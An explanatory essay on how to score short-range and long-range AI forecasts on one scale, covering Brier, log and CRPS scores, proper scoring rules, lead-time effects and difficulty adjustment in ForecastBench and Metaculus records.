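# Scoring short-range and long-range AI forecasts on one scale

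## What is being scored, and by which rules?

AI forecasting means recording checkable claims about how artificial intelligence will develop, such as when a system will pass a given test, how much AI companies will earn, or when machines will match people at most intellectual work. Researchers, companies and hobbyists all make such forecasts, often with a probability attached. It is hard to call a single forecast of 30% right or wrong, even after the event happens, so graders use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first scoring rules to meteorologists. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but AI forecasts look anywhere from a month to most of a century ahead, and it is not obvious that one formula can grade both ends of that range fairly.

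### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast is a probability that an event happens by a date. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, as Christiano reported in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The lead time, the period between making a forecast and learning its outcome, was about three years and eight months.

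Someone still has to rule on what happened, using criteria written in advance. This ruling is called the resolution, and it can depend on small differences in wording. Traders on a prediction market about the same bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, were unsure whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of 2025. Christiano preferred the stricter reading because he had given his 8% probability for that one. The market eventually resolved yes, and he confirmed the result.

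Other forecasts predict the value of a quantity on a given date. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey that collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. About half the questions were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The rest were about real-world effects, such as company revenue, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A forecaster can answer such a question with a single number or with a probability distribution over many numbers.

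The third kind is a distribution over the date of a milestone. One example is the combined forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the online forecasting platform Metaculus. In February 2025 its median was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By late October 2025 the median was June 2033. Any such distribution contains many forecasts of whether the milestone will be reached by a given date. The February distribution, for example, implied a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 50% chance by April 2030.

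In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) what year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 2.3%, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

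### Base rates and calibration

A forecaster who knows nothing specific about a question can fall back on the base rate, the share of comparable questions that resolve yes. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) illustrates this with ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart did best to say 30% every time. For an AI milestone with no precedent, people can disagree about which questions are comparable.

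Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% should happen. Brier's paper includes a poorly calibrated series of 85 rain forecasts, in which it rained on only about half the occasions given a probability of 80% or more.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain on each of Brier's ten occasions is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim as sharpness subject to calibration. A forecast is sharp when it concentrates its probability on few outcomes. A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number.

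### The Brier score, the log score and the CRPS

Write $q$ for the stated probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = (q - y)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Brier's own version of the score adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score. His scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. The constant 30% forecast above scores 0.42 in his paper and 0.21 in the form used here. Gneiting and Raftery also use the two-category form, but they reverse the sign so that higher is better. Anyone comparing scores between papers has to check both the scale and the sign.

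The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln q \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad -\ln(1-q) \ \text{ if it does not}$$

Lower is again better with the log score, but the penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

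The olympiad forecasts come out as follows under the two rules. (Christiano settled on treating Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.)

| Forecaster | Probability given to the outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 1.83 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |

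The Brier and log scores always rank forecasts of a single event in the same order, but they weight the differences between forecasts differently, which can reverse a ranking over many questions. Suppose ten events all happen. Ann gave nine of them 90% and the tenth 1%, while Bob gave all ten 65%. Ann has the better average Brier score (0.107 against 0.123), but Bob has the better average log score (0.43 against 0.56) because the log score penalizes Ann's 1% forecast so heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data will not remove such disagreements between imperfect forecasters, so whoever picks the rule has to decide how heavily to penalize a confident miss.

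For a distribution over a number or a date, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to the outcome being $x$ or lower, and let $y$ now stand for the value that occurs:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 when the threshold $x$ is at or above the outcome and 0 when it is below. The integrand at each threshold is therefore the Brier score for the yes/no question "will the outcome be $x$ or lower?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds.

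Suppose a forecaster gives half her probability to the start of 2027 and half to the start of 2031, and the milestone arrives at the start of 2031. For every date between those two, she gave a 50% chance that the milestone would have arrived by then, and it had not, so her squared error is 0.25. Over four years, that adds up to a CRPS of 1 year. A colleague who had named the start of 2027 with certainty would score 4 years. Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS of a single-value forecast always equals its absolute error. The CRPS is also in the unit of the thing forecast (years here, dollars or percentage points elsewhere), so it can't simply be averaged with Brier scores.

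### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by reporting the number that would score best instead of the one they believed. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

The Brier score passes, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. The expected score is

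$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The second is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so reporting $p$ is the unique best choice.

Absolute error, $|q - y|$, looks just as sensible and fails. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q \;=\; p + q(1-2p)$$

The expected absolute error is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 100% when $p$ is above one half and 0% when it is below. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects an absolute error of 0.42, and can cut that to 0.30 by reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

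A milder defect of counting correct calls is that it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit, since "correct" usually means that the stated probability fell on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this measure is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but they can expect the same score if they report a more extreme one on the same side of 50%.

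It is easy to make a proper scoring rule improper by accident. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. They argue that it stays strictly proper because it preserves the order of scores. A reader correctly objected that on a single question the index reduces to absolute error, which is not a proper score. The problem should mostly fade over many questions, because the average Brier score then varies little around its expected value. The index seems harmless as a way of displaying results.

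An improper scoring rule can rank a biased forecaster above one who uses the same information correctly, as a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows. The simulated forecasters predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. One used all the available information correctly, while another had the same information but systematically predicted failure too early. The CRPS put the correct forecaster ahead of the biased one, 0.495 months to 0.576, and so did the log score. An improper rule that simply rewards the probability density placed on the actual failure time put the biased forecaster first.

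### Why a near score and a far score do not compare

A strictly proper rule gives each forecaster a reason to be honest on each question. It does not make scores on different questions comparable.

Consider two forecasts that both turned out on the side of yes. One gave 95% to an event three months away, the other 30% to an event five years away. The Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.49, a ratio of nearly 200. It is tempting to conclude that the first forecaster is far better. But suppose both stated exactly the true probability, in the sense of the best estimate that anyone could have made from the evidence at the time:

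| | Three months ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and true probability | 95% | 30% |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.0025 | 0.49 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.9025 | 0.09 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.21 |

The last row is the $p(1-p)$ from the proof above, the part of the expected score that skill cannot remove. It is more than four times as large for the far question. The rest of the gap is luck, because the 30% event happened to occur.

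If the near forecaster instead gives 75% to events whose true probability is 95%, she is off by 20 points every time. Her expected score rises by $0.2^2$ to 0.0875, still less than half the 0.21 that a flawless forecaster expects on the far questions. A ranking by raw average would put her first, and more data would only make that ranking more certain.

Gneiting and Raftery's general rule is that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise the grader has to separate how predictable the events were from how well the forecaster predicted them. Even when the situations are the same, scores need interpretation because forecasters may know different amounts. Taggart and colleagues simulated three forecasters who made the best possible use of what they knew. They scored 0.495, 0.949 and 1.374 months, from the best informed to the least informed.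 A person forecasting five years out is a little like the third forecaster, honest and competent but short of information.

A long-range question can still be easier than a short-range one. If a distant event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of about 0.01, which is better than the score for the near question in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a simple rule of predicting no change did well in its tournament, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A fixed discount for long lead times would therefore not make the scores comparable. A grader needs an estimate of how hard each question was, which difficulty adjustment is meant to provide.

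### What people want a common scale for

One use of a common scale is deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. Long-range questions matter most to policy but resolve last. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute reported on them. Its researchers hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge who was credible about the distant future, which requires scores that mean the same thing at both ranges.

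A second use is weighting forecasts that disagree. The standard method multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had started with equal weights, the olympiad result would have left Yudkowsky with twice Christiano's weight (16% over 8%, a one-bit difference in log score). The opposite result would have given Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight (92% over 84%). Christiano first proposed these factors and then moved them to a footnote, conceding that neither man had thought carefully about the question. One commenter wanted a factor nearer 1.05. The calculation is sound if the two probabilities fairly represent two competing models of the world, but that is doubtful when they come from a few hours' thought about one contest.

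Scoring can also hold forecasters accountable. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, recorded its predictions for 2025 in advance and compared them with events. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported that the combined survey forecast had been about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Outsiders would like to hold AI companies to their predictions in the same way, but a company can change the outcome when it forecasts a system it is building, and the proof of honesty above assumes that forecasters can't affect outcomes.

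## Does accuracy fall with lead time, and why do raw scores hide it?

Forecasts should get less accurate as lead time grows, because more of what decides the outcome has yet to happen. Yet on some forecasting sites, predictions made years ahead have better average Brier scores than predictions made months ahead. This is probably because people answer different questions at different lead times, and some of those questions are easier.

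### One study, three comparisons

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, first published in 2020 by the pseudonymous author niplav and later revised, compares Brier scores with lead times in three ways. It uses about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists write and judge their own questions. The first comparison pools all the forecasts. The second averages the scores on each question and compares them with the time between the question's opening and its resolution. The third compares earlier and later forecasts on the same question.

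| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | Slightly worse at long lead times (correlation 0.02) | Slightly better (−0.02) |
| Question against question | No detectable trend (−0.01) | Slightly better (−0.05) |
| Within one question | Worse | Worse |

The pooled correlations are close to zero. An extra year of lead time is associated with a Brier score about 0.005 worse on Metaculus and 0.003 better on PredictionBook. Both results are statistically significant by the usual tests, but those tests treat every forecast as independent, and the 48,000 Metaculus forecasts cover only 557 questions.

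Within a single question the effect is much larger. niplav fitted a straight line to the scores on each question and averaged the slopes, giving more weight to questions with more forecasts. A forecast made a month earlier scored about 0.09 worse on Metaculus and 0.07 worse on PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts. These slopes can't hold over long lead times, because the averaged lines pass the worst possible score after about a year. But it makes sense that earlier forecasts score worse, since news that settles the question keeps arriving as the date approaches.

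niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than chance. Using the pooled data, the answer ranged from less than a day to 18 years, depending on the site and the type of curve. I.e. the pooled data can't really tell anyone how far ahead forecasting works.

### How the mix of questions reverses the trend

Suppose that a site has two kinds of question. Close calls could go either way, such as whether a lab will release a model this quarter. Long shots concern drastic events and usually resolve no. Forecasters make most of their near forecasts on close calls and most of their far forecasts on long shots. The numbers here are invented:

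| | Average Brier score one month ahead | Average Brier score one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | 0.20 (90 forecasts) | 0.24 (10 forecasts) |
| Long shots | 0.04 (10 forecasts) | 0.08 (90 forecasts) |
| All forecasts | 0.184 | 0.096 |

On each kind of question, the score is 0.04 worse at the longer lead time. The pooled score is nevertheless almost half as large at one year as at one month, because easy questions make up most of the one-year forecasts. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. niplav thinks it explains the PredictionBook results, where scores improve with lead time across questions but worsen within them. A reader of the study made a simple adjustment for difficulty by subtracting each question's average score from the score of every forecast on it. After this adjustment, longer lead times went with worse scores on both sites, though the correlation was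 very small.

Long-range questions can be easier partly because of low base rates. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets an average Brier score of 0.25 when half the questions resolve yes, but 0.09 when only a tenth do. On Metaculus, questions with longer lifespans resolved yes somewhat less often (the correlation between lifespan and resolving yes was −0.13).

Part of this pattern arises because graders measure lead time to the date a question resolves rather than to its deadline. Suppose a forecast from January 2024 gives the probability that an AI will pass some test by the end of 2027. If an AI passes in July 2024, the question resolves then and the forecast has a lead time of six months. If no AI passes, the same forecast has a lead time of four years. For questions like this one, yes outcomes therefore get shorter lead times than no outcomes, even though the deadline is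 the same. Sorting forecasts by the time left until the deadline would avoid the problem.

### Forecasters expect too much to happen

Average scores can improve with lead time even while a particular bias gets worse. Charles Dillon found this in a 2021 analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which used 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts and 798 resolved Metaculus questions. The PredictionBook scores were as follows:

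| Lead time | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with lead time. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts. The correction lowers a stated 70% to about 64% for an event less than a year away and to about 49% for one more than five years away. He warned against relying on the exact numbers. His caution is justified because, for events more than five years away, the correction turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative probability.

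The long-range PredictionBook forecasts could be more biased and still score better because they leaned more towards no, which was usually the right answer. On Metaculus, scores instead worsened from 0.151 at under a year to about 0.17 at longer lead times.

Dillon suspected that forecasters neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions are about whether some specific thing will happen, and people may hesitate to give a low probability to a plausible event that still has years to happen.

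Newer evidence supports a different explanation. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, used Metaculus data from August 2024 to compare events that have a fixed date, such as elections, with events that can happen at any time before a deadline, as most AI milestones can. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date events happened, but only 17.1% of those that could happen at any time did.

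Hoga and Lehmann's explanation is impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, but if it doesn't happen, forecasters have to wait until the deadline. A forecaster who prefers to get points sooner therefore gains by reporting a higher probability than she believes. In the simplest version of their model, a forecaster believes an event has a 25% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early. If she values an early Brier score 50% more than a late one, her best report is 32%. This is another case where a proper scoring rule stops being proper because of how people use it.

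Hoga and Lehmann found that the difference remained when they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's records on the two kinds of question. I don't think this rules out Dillon's explanation. Questions about events that can happen at any time are also the ones where the default is that nothing happens, and a forecaster who neglects base rates would make the same error without any impatience.

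### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Samples of AI questions are small. The scores here are average Brier scores from Metaculus's public track record as of 2023. The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the result closer to 0% or 100%.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
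|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

Neither forecast shows a solid trend with lead time. The community seems to do worse than a coin flip a year ahead, while the Metaculus Prediction seems to improve further ahead, but the rows cover different questions, because only 13 of the 46 had been open for a year. A few outcomes could also change the averages. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it turns out right and 0.49 if it turns out wrong, so reversing the outcomes of two such forecasts would change a 13-question average by about 0.06. The community's score worsened by less than that, from 0.198 to 0.254, and reversing just one outcome would outweigh the Metaculus Prediction's improvement.

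Each row uses the same questions for both columns, so the mix of questions can't explain why the columns move in opposite directions. The weighting may have helped the Metaculus Prediction, or a few of its confident forecasts may have been right by luck. The three-year row has only one question, on which the Metaculus Prediction assigned about 92% to the actual outcome and the community prediction about 46%.

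Even in the larger sample covering all subjects, scores are erratic at long lead times. As lead time grew, the community's average score worsened from 0.092 at resolution to 0.145 at one year (334 questions), improved to 0.133 at three years (57 questions), then worsened to 0.278 at five years (8 questions).

Critics had already pointed to the community's average of 0.237 on AI questions, taken over each question's whole life, as close to chance. Metaculus replied with its own review, which used a broader definition of AI and covered 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates. On the yes/no questions the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. On the other 88, the community's CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. (Metaculus rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1.)

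The review also argues that 0.207 can be a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a worse score on any event with a true probability between 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

This is a good reply to anyone who reads 0.207 as proof of incompetence, but a weaker one to the charge of near-chance accuracy, because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, is also an easy baseline to beat. In a similar set of AI questions from 2023, 36.5% resolved yes, and forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232. The community's score is 17% lower than 0.25 but only 11% lower than 0.232. Nobody knew the 36.5% in advance, so the fair baseline probably lies somewhere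 between the two. The review averages each forecast over the life of its question, so it can't show how accuracy changes with lead time.

### Newer records, and the shortage of long ones

Track records from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that accuracy falls with lead time over short periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets at different times before resolution, down to the last three hours. Both generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at the longer lead times, but the market incorporated late news faster and was the most accurate near resolution.

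Other recent records stop at about a year. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made forecasts for the end of 2025 no more than 13 months ahead. Metaculus's *FutureEval spring results* includes questions on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 and on the average price of petrol in the US that April. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would add data for medium lead times but not for the longest ones.

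Older studies of technology forecasting cover longer lead times. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at lead times of up to ten years, and only 14% at 11 years or more. That looks like the expected decline, but people forecasting more than a decade ahead may choose bolder technologies, and a raw success rate, like a raw Brier score, doesn't adjust for difficulty.

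There is very little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts about AI beyond three years. The 2023 Metaculus record had one resolved AI question with a lead time that long, and AI made up only 2–3% of the predictions in the later data that Hoga and Lehmann used. More long-range questions have resolved since 2023, but those that resolve before their deadlines are a biased sample, because a question on whether an AI will reach some milestone by 2040 can usually resolve early only if the answer is yes.

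Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this bias on 2,018 Metaculus questions, 35 of which had resolved early and still had deadlines in the future. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, enough to hide part of any tendency to overestimate the chance of yes. Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record. For AI, this rule excludes milestones that have already been reached but whose distant deadlines have not passed, which further shrinks the sample of long-range forecasts.

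## How can the difficulty of a question be taken out of the score?

Brier scores depend far more on the questions than on who answers them. In a test of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the share due to question difficulty at 62% on a different set. Comparing forecasters who answered different questions therefore requires correcting for difficulty. One can divide a forecaster's error by the error of a reference forecast, subtract the reference's error from it, compare the forecaster with others who answered the same question, or estimate ability and difficulty together with a statistical model.

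### Dividing and subtracting

A reference forecast is a simple or public forecast of the same events, such as a base rate or a market price. Write $S$ for the forecaster's average error and $R$ for the reference's average error on the same questions. The skill score is the fraction of the reference's error that the forecaster avoided, and the difference is the amount:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{R}, \qquad \text{Difference} = R - S$$

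Both are zero for a forecaster who only matches the reference and positive for one who beats it, but they can disagree about who did better. Suppose Carla answered only questions one month ahead and Dev answered only questions five years ahead (the numbers are invented):

| | Carla, one month | Dev, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's error | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster's error | 0.03 | 0.20 |
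| Skill score | 25% | 20% |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Carla scores higher on skill, but Dev's score on difference is five times hers. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two formulas measure different things.

The argument for subtracting starts from the expected Brier score, which is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$ when the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$. If the reference reports $r$, the expected difference is

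$$(r-p)^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Subtracting the forecaster's expected error from the reference's cancels $p(1-p)$, the part that skill cannot remove. The skill score divides that difference by the reference's expected error, so $p(1-p)$ stays in the denominator. Suppose one event has a true probability of 95% and another has 30%, and for each the reference is ten points too low while the forecaster states the true probability. The expected difference is 0.01 for both events. The skill score is 17% for the first, where the forecaster's expected error is 0.0475 and the reference's is 0.0575, but less than 5% for the second, where they are 0.21 and 0.22, even though both forecasters corrected the same mistake.

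The argument for dividing is that a good reference leaves little room for improvement. Even with perfect foresight, Carla could have gained only 0.04, which is less than Dev's 0.05. Ideally, we would compare how much of the avoidable error each forecaster avoided, but that would require knowing the true probabilities.

Dividing question by question also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose the reference gives an event 20% and the forecaster agrees. If she says so, her skill score is zero whatever happens. If she reports 1.5% instead, her expected skill score is 69%, because the reference's error is only 0.04 when the event doesn't happen, and she avoids nearly all of it. Averaging the errors over many questions and dividing once removes most of the incentive to misreport. Subtracting doesn't create that incentive, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

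A university forecasting contest asked participants to predict three quantities at five lead times. The organisers ranked the participants within each of the 15 categories and added up the ranks, so that the larger errors at long lead times wouldn't dominate. *Learning to forecast* (2022) compares this method with adding skill scores and with adding raw scores. It concludes that adding raw scores doesn't adjust for differences in scale but has the strongest case for being proper.

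*Beyond Brier*, an unreviewed preprint, points out that when everyone answers the same questions, subtracting a reference's error changes every forecaster's average by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. The correction affects rankings only when people answered different questions, which is usually the case when one forecasts next month and another forecasts the 2030s.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

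Other people's forecasts can serve as the reference. The Metaculus peer score, as Murphy defines it, is

$$\text{Peer} = 100 \times (\ln p - \ln G)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and $G$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. The logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, so the peer score is a difference between log scores. Higher is better. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had been the only two people forecasting the olympiad result, Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned him about +69 and Christiano's 8% would have earned him −69.

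Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so each score depends on who else took part. An average forecaster gets a positive score against a weak field and a negative one against a strong field. If mostly specialists answer the five-year questions and everyone answers the one-month questions, the same peer score represents more ability on the five-year questions. A peer score also can't show that the whole group was wrong.

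*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much forecasters' scores differed, so that people can't improve their scores by picking easy questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) does the same for each question on each day. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on one scale, but it makes a trivial gap look large when nearly everyone agrees. The standard deviation also depends on the outcome, so a forecaster can face an incentive like the one described earlier, to report 1.5%.

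Daily comparison has a clear advantage when lead times differ, because someone who forecasts early knows less than someone who forecasts just before resolution. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing each forecast with the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people, so an early forecast is graded against other early forecasts.

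Prizes can discourage honest reporting even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments discouraged people from sharing information and encouraged them to misstate their probabilities, because only the top few places earned money. A forecaster who needs to finish near the top may do better with a few extreme forecasts than with accurate ones.

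### Choosing the reference forecast

Comparing forecasts with the same reference on every question does not adjust for difficulty. Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which compares each forecast with 50%. On that score, someone who answers only uncertain questions will still look worse than someone who answers only easy ones.

A base rate is a harder reference to beat than 50%. On the Metaculus AI questions, using the observed base rate instead of 50% cut the community's skill score from 17% to 11%.

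Market prices and crowd forecasts adapt to each question, so they come closest to measuring its difficulty, but their quality may change with lead time. In the Carla and Dev example, the five-year reference has an error of 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. If Carla beat a well-informed market and Dev beat a coin flip, neither their skill scores nor their differences from the reference are comparable. A scale that covers both ranges needs references that are about equally well informed for their lead times, and this can't be checked directly for questions that haven't resolved.

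### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A grader without a good reference can try to work out difficulty from the scores themselves. The simplest model assumes that

$$S_{ij} = a_i + d_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the error of forecaster $i$ on question $j$, $a_i$ is that forecaster's tendency to err, $d_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is luck. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model, because every forecaster and every question gets its own constant. A computer finds the constants that best fit all the scores.

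This works only if some people answered both short-range and long-range questions. Carla's error of 0.03 is the sum of her own constant and the difficulty of the one-month questions. Dev's 0.20 is the sum of his constant and the difficulty of the five-year questions. Any assumption about which of them is better fits these two numbers perfectly:

| Assumption about ability | Extra difficulty of the five-year questions |
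|---|---|
| Dev is better by 0.05 | 0.22 |
| They are equally good | 0.17 |
| Carla is better by 0.05 | 0.12 |

Now suppose Erin answered both sets, with an error of 0.04 at one month and 0.22 at five years. The model then estimates that the five-year questions are harder by 0.18, which makes Dev better than Carla by 0.01. If Erin's errors had been 0.05 and 0.21 instead, Carla would have been ahead by 0.01, because the model's estimate of the difference in difficulty depends entirely on Erin's errors.

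It also depends on Erin being equally good at both ranges. If she is a short-range specialist, her poor long-range results will make the five-year questions look harder than they are, and Dev will get too much credit. A grader could let ability vary with lead time, but would then need many people like Erin and some other information about how hard the questions were.

Item response theory, which researchers developed for school tests, uses a richer model. In a common version, the chance that person $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

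$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $k_j$ is its discrimination, i.e. how sharply the item separates strong from weak candidates. Versions for forecasting replace right and wrong answers with stated probabilities.

Discrimination is useful for long-range questions because a question can be hard in two ways. It may require knowledge that only good forecasters have, or it may depend mostly on luck, in which case the answer reveals little about a forecaster's skill. A model with a separate discrimination $k_j$ for each question can give the second kind less weight, but estimating $k_j$ takes a lot of data. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a set of slides on this approach, reports that question difficulties stayed reasonably stable over a month. The analysis set discrimination to 1 for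 every question, however, because estimating it reliably needed a larger sample.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

The most complete test of these methods is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), an ongoing contest between language models and people. Each round, held every two weeks, has 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

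The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and newer models have answered later sets. The organisers first ranked everyone by raw Brier score, but this stopped working once forecasters no longer shared the same questions. They then switched to a difficulty-adjusted score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe:

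$$\text{Adjusted score} = (q - y)^2 - d_j + \bar{d}$$

$q$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. The average difficulty $\bar{d}$ is the same for every forecaster and only brings the result back to a familiar range. For a dataset question, the difficulty $d_j$ comes from a two-way fixed effects model. For a market question on the main leaderboard, $d_j$ is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

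Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. Her squared error is 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market's. On another question, the market gives 20%, she gives 30%, and that event also happens. Her squared error is 0.49, but that is 0.15 better than the market's. Difficulty measured this way includes bad luck, since a question counts as very hard whenever a confident market turns out wrong. This is useful because subtracting the market's error removes much of the luck that it shared with the forecaster.

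Bastani and colleagues write that the adjustment allows a fair comparison of any two forecasters, even if they had no questions in common. But they concede that confidence in the ranking falls as the overlap shrinks. GPT-4.5, the best model in their autumn 2025 results, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them relied on other models. If one of those models was trained on data up to 2023, it would probably get worse at questions about 2026, and the difficulty estimates for those questions would be too high. The organisers therefore drop each model from the difficulty estimates a year after its training data ends.

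The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports the results from the institute's methodology paper. The figures are correlations between the true ranking and the ranking that each method produced, and 1 means a perfect match:

| Method | Correlation with true ranking |
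|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Skill score (a variant of it) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

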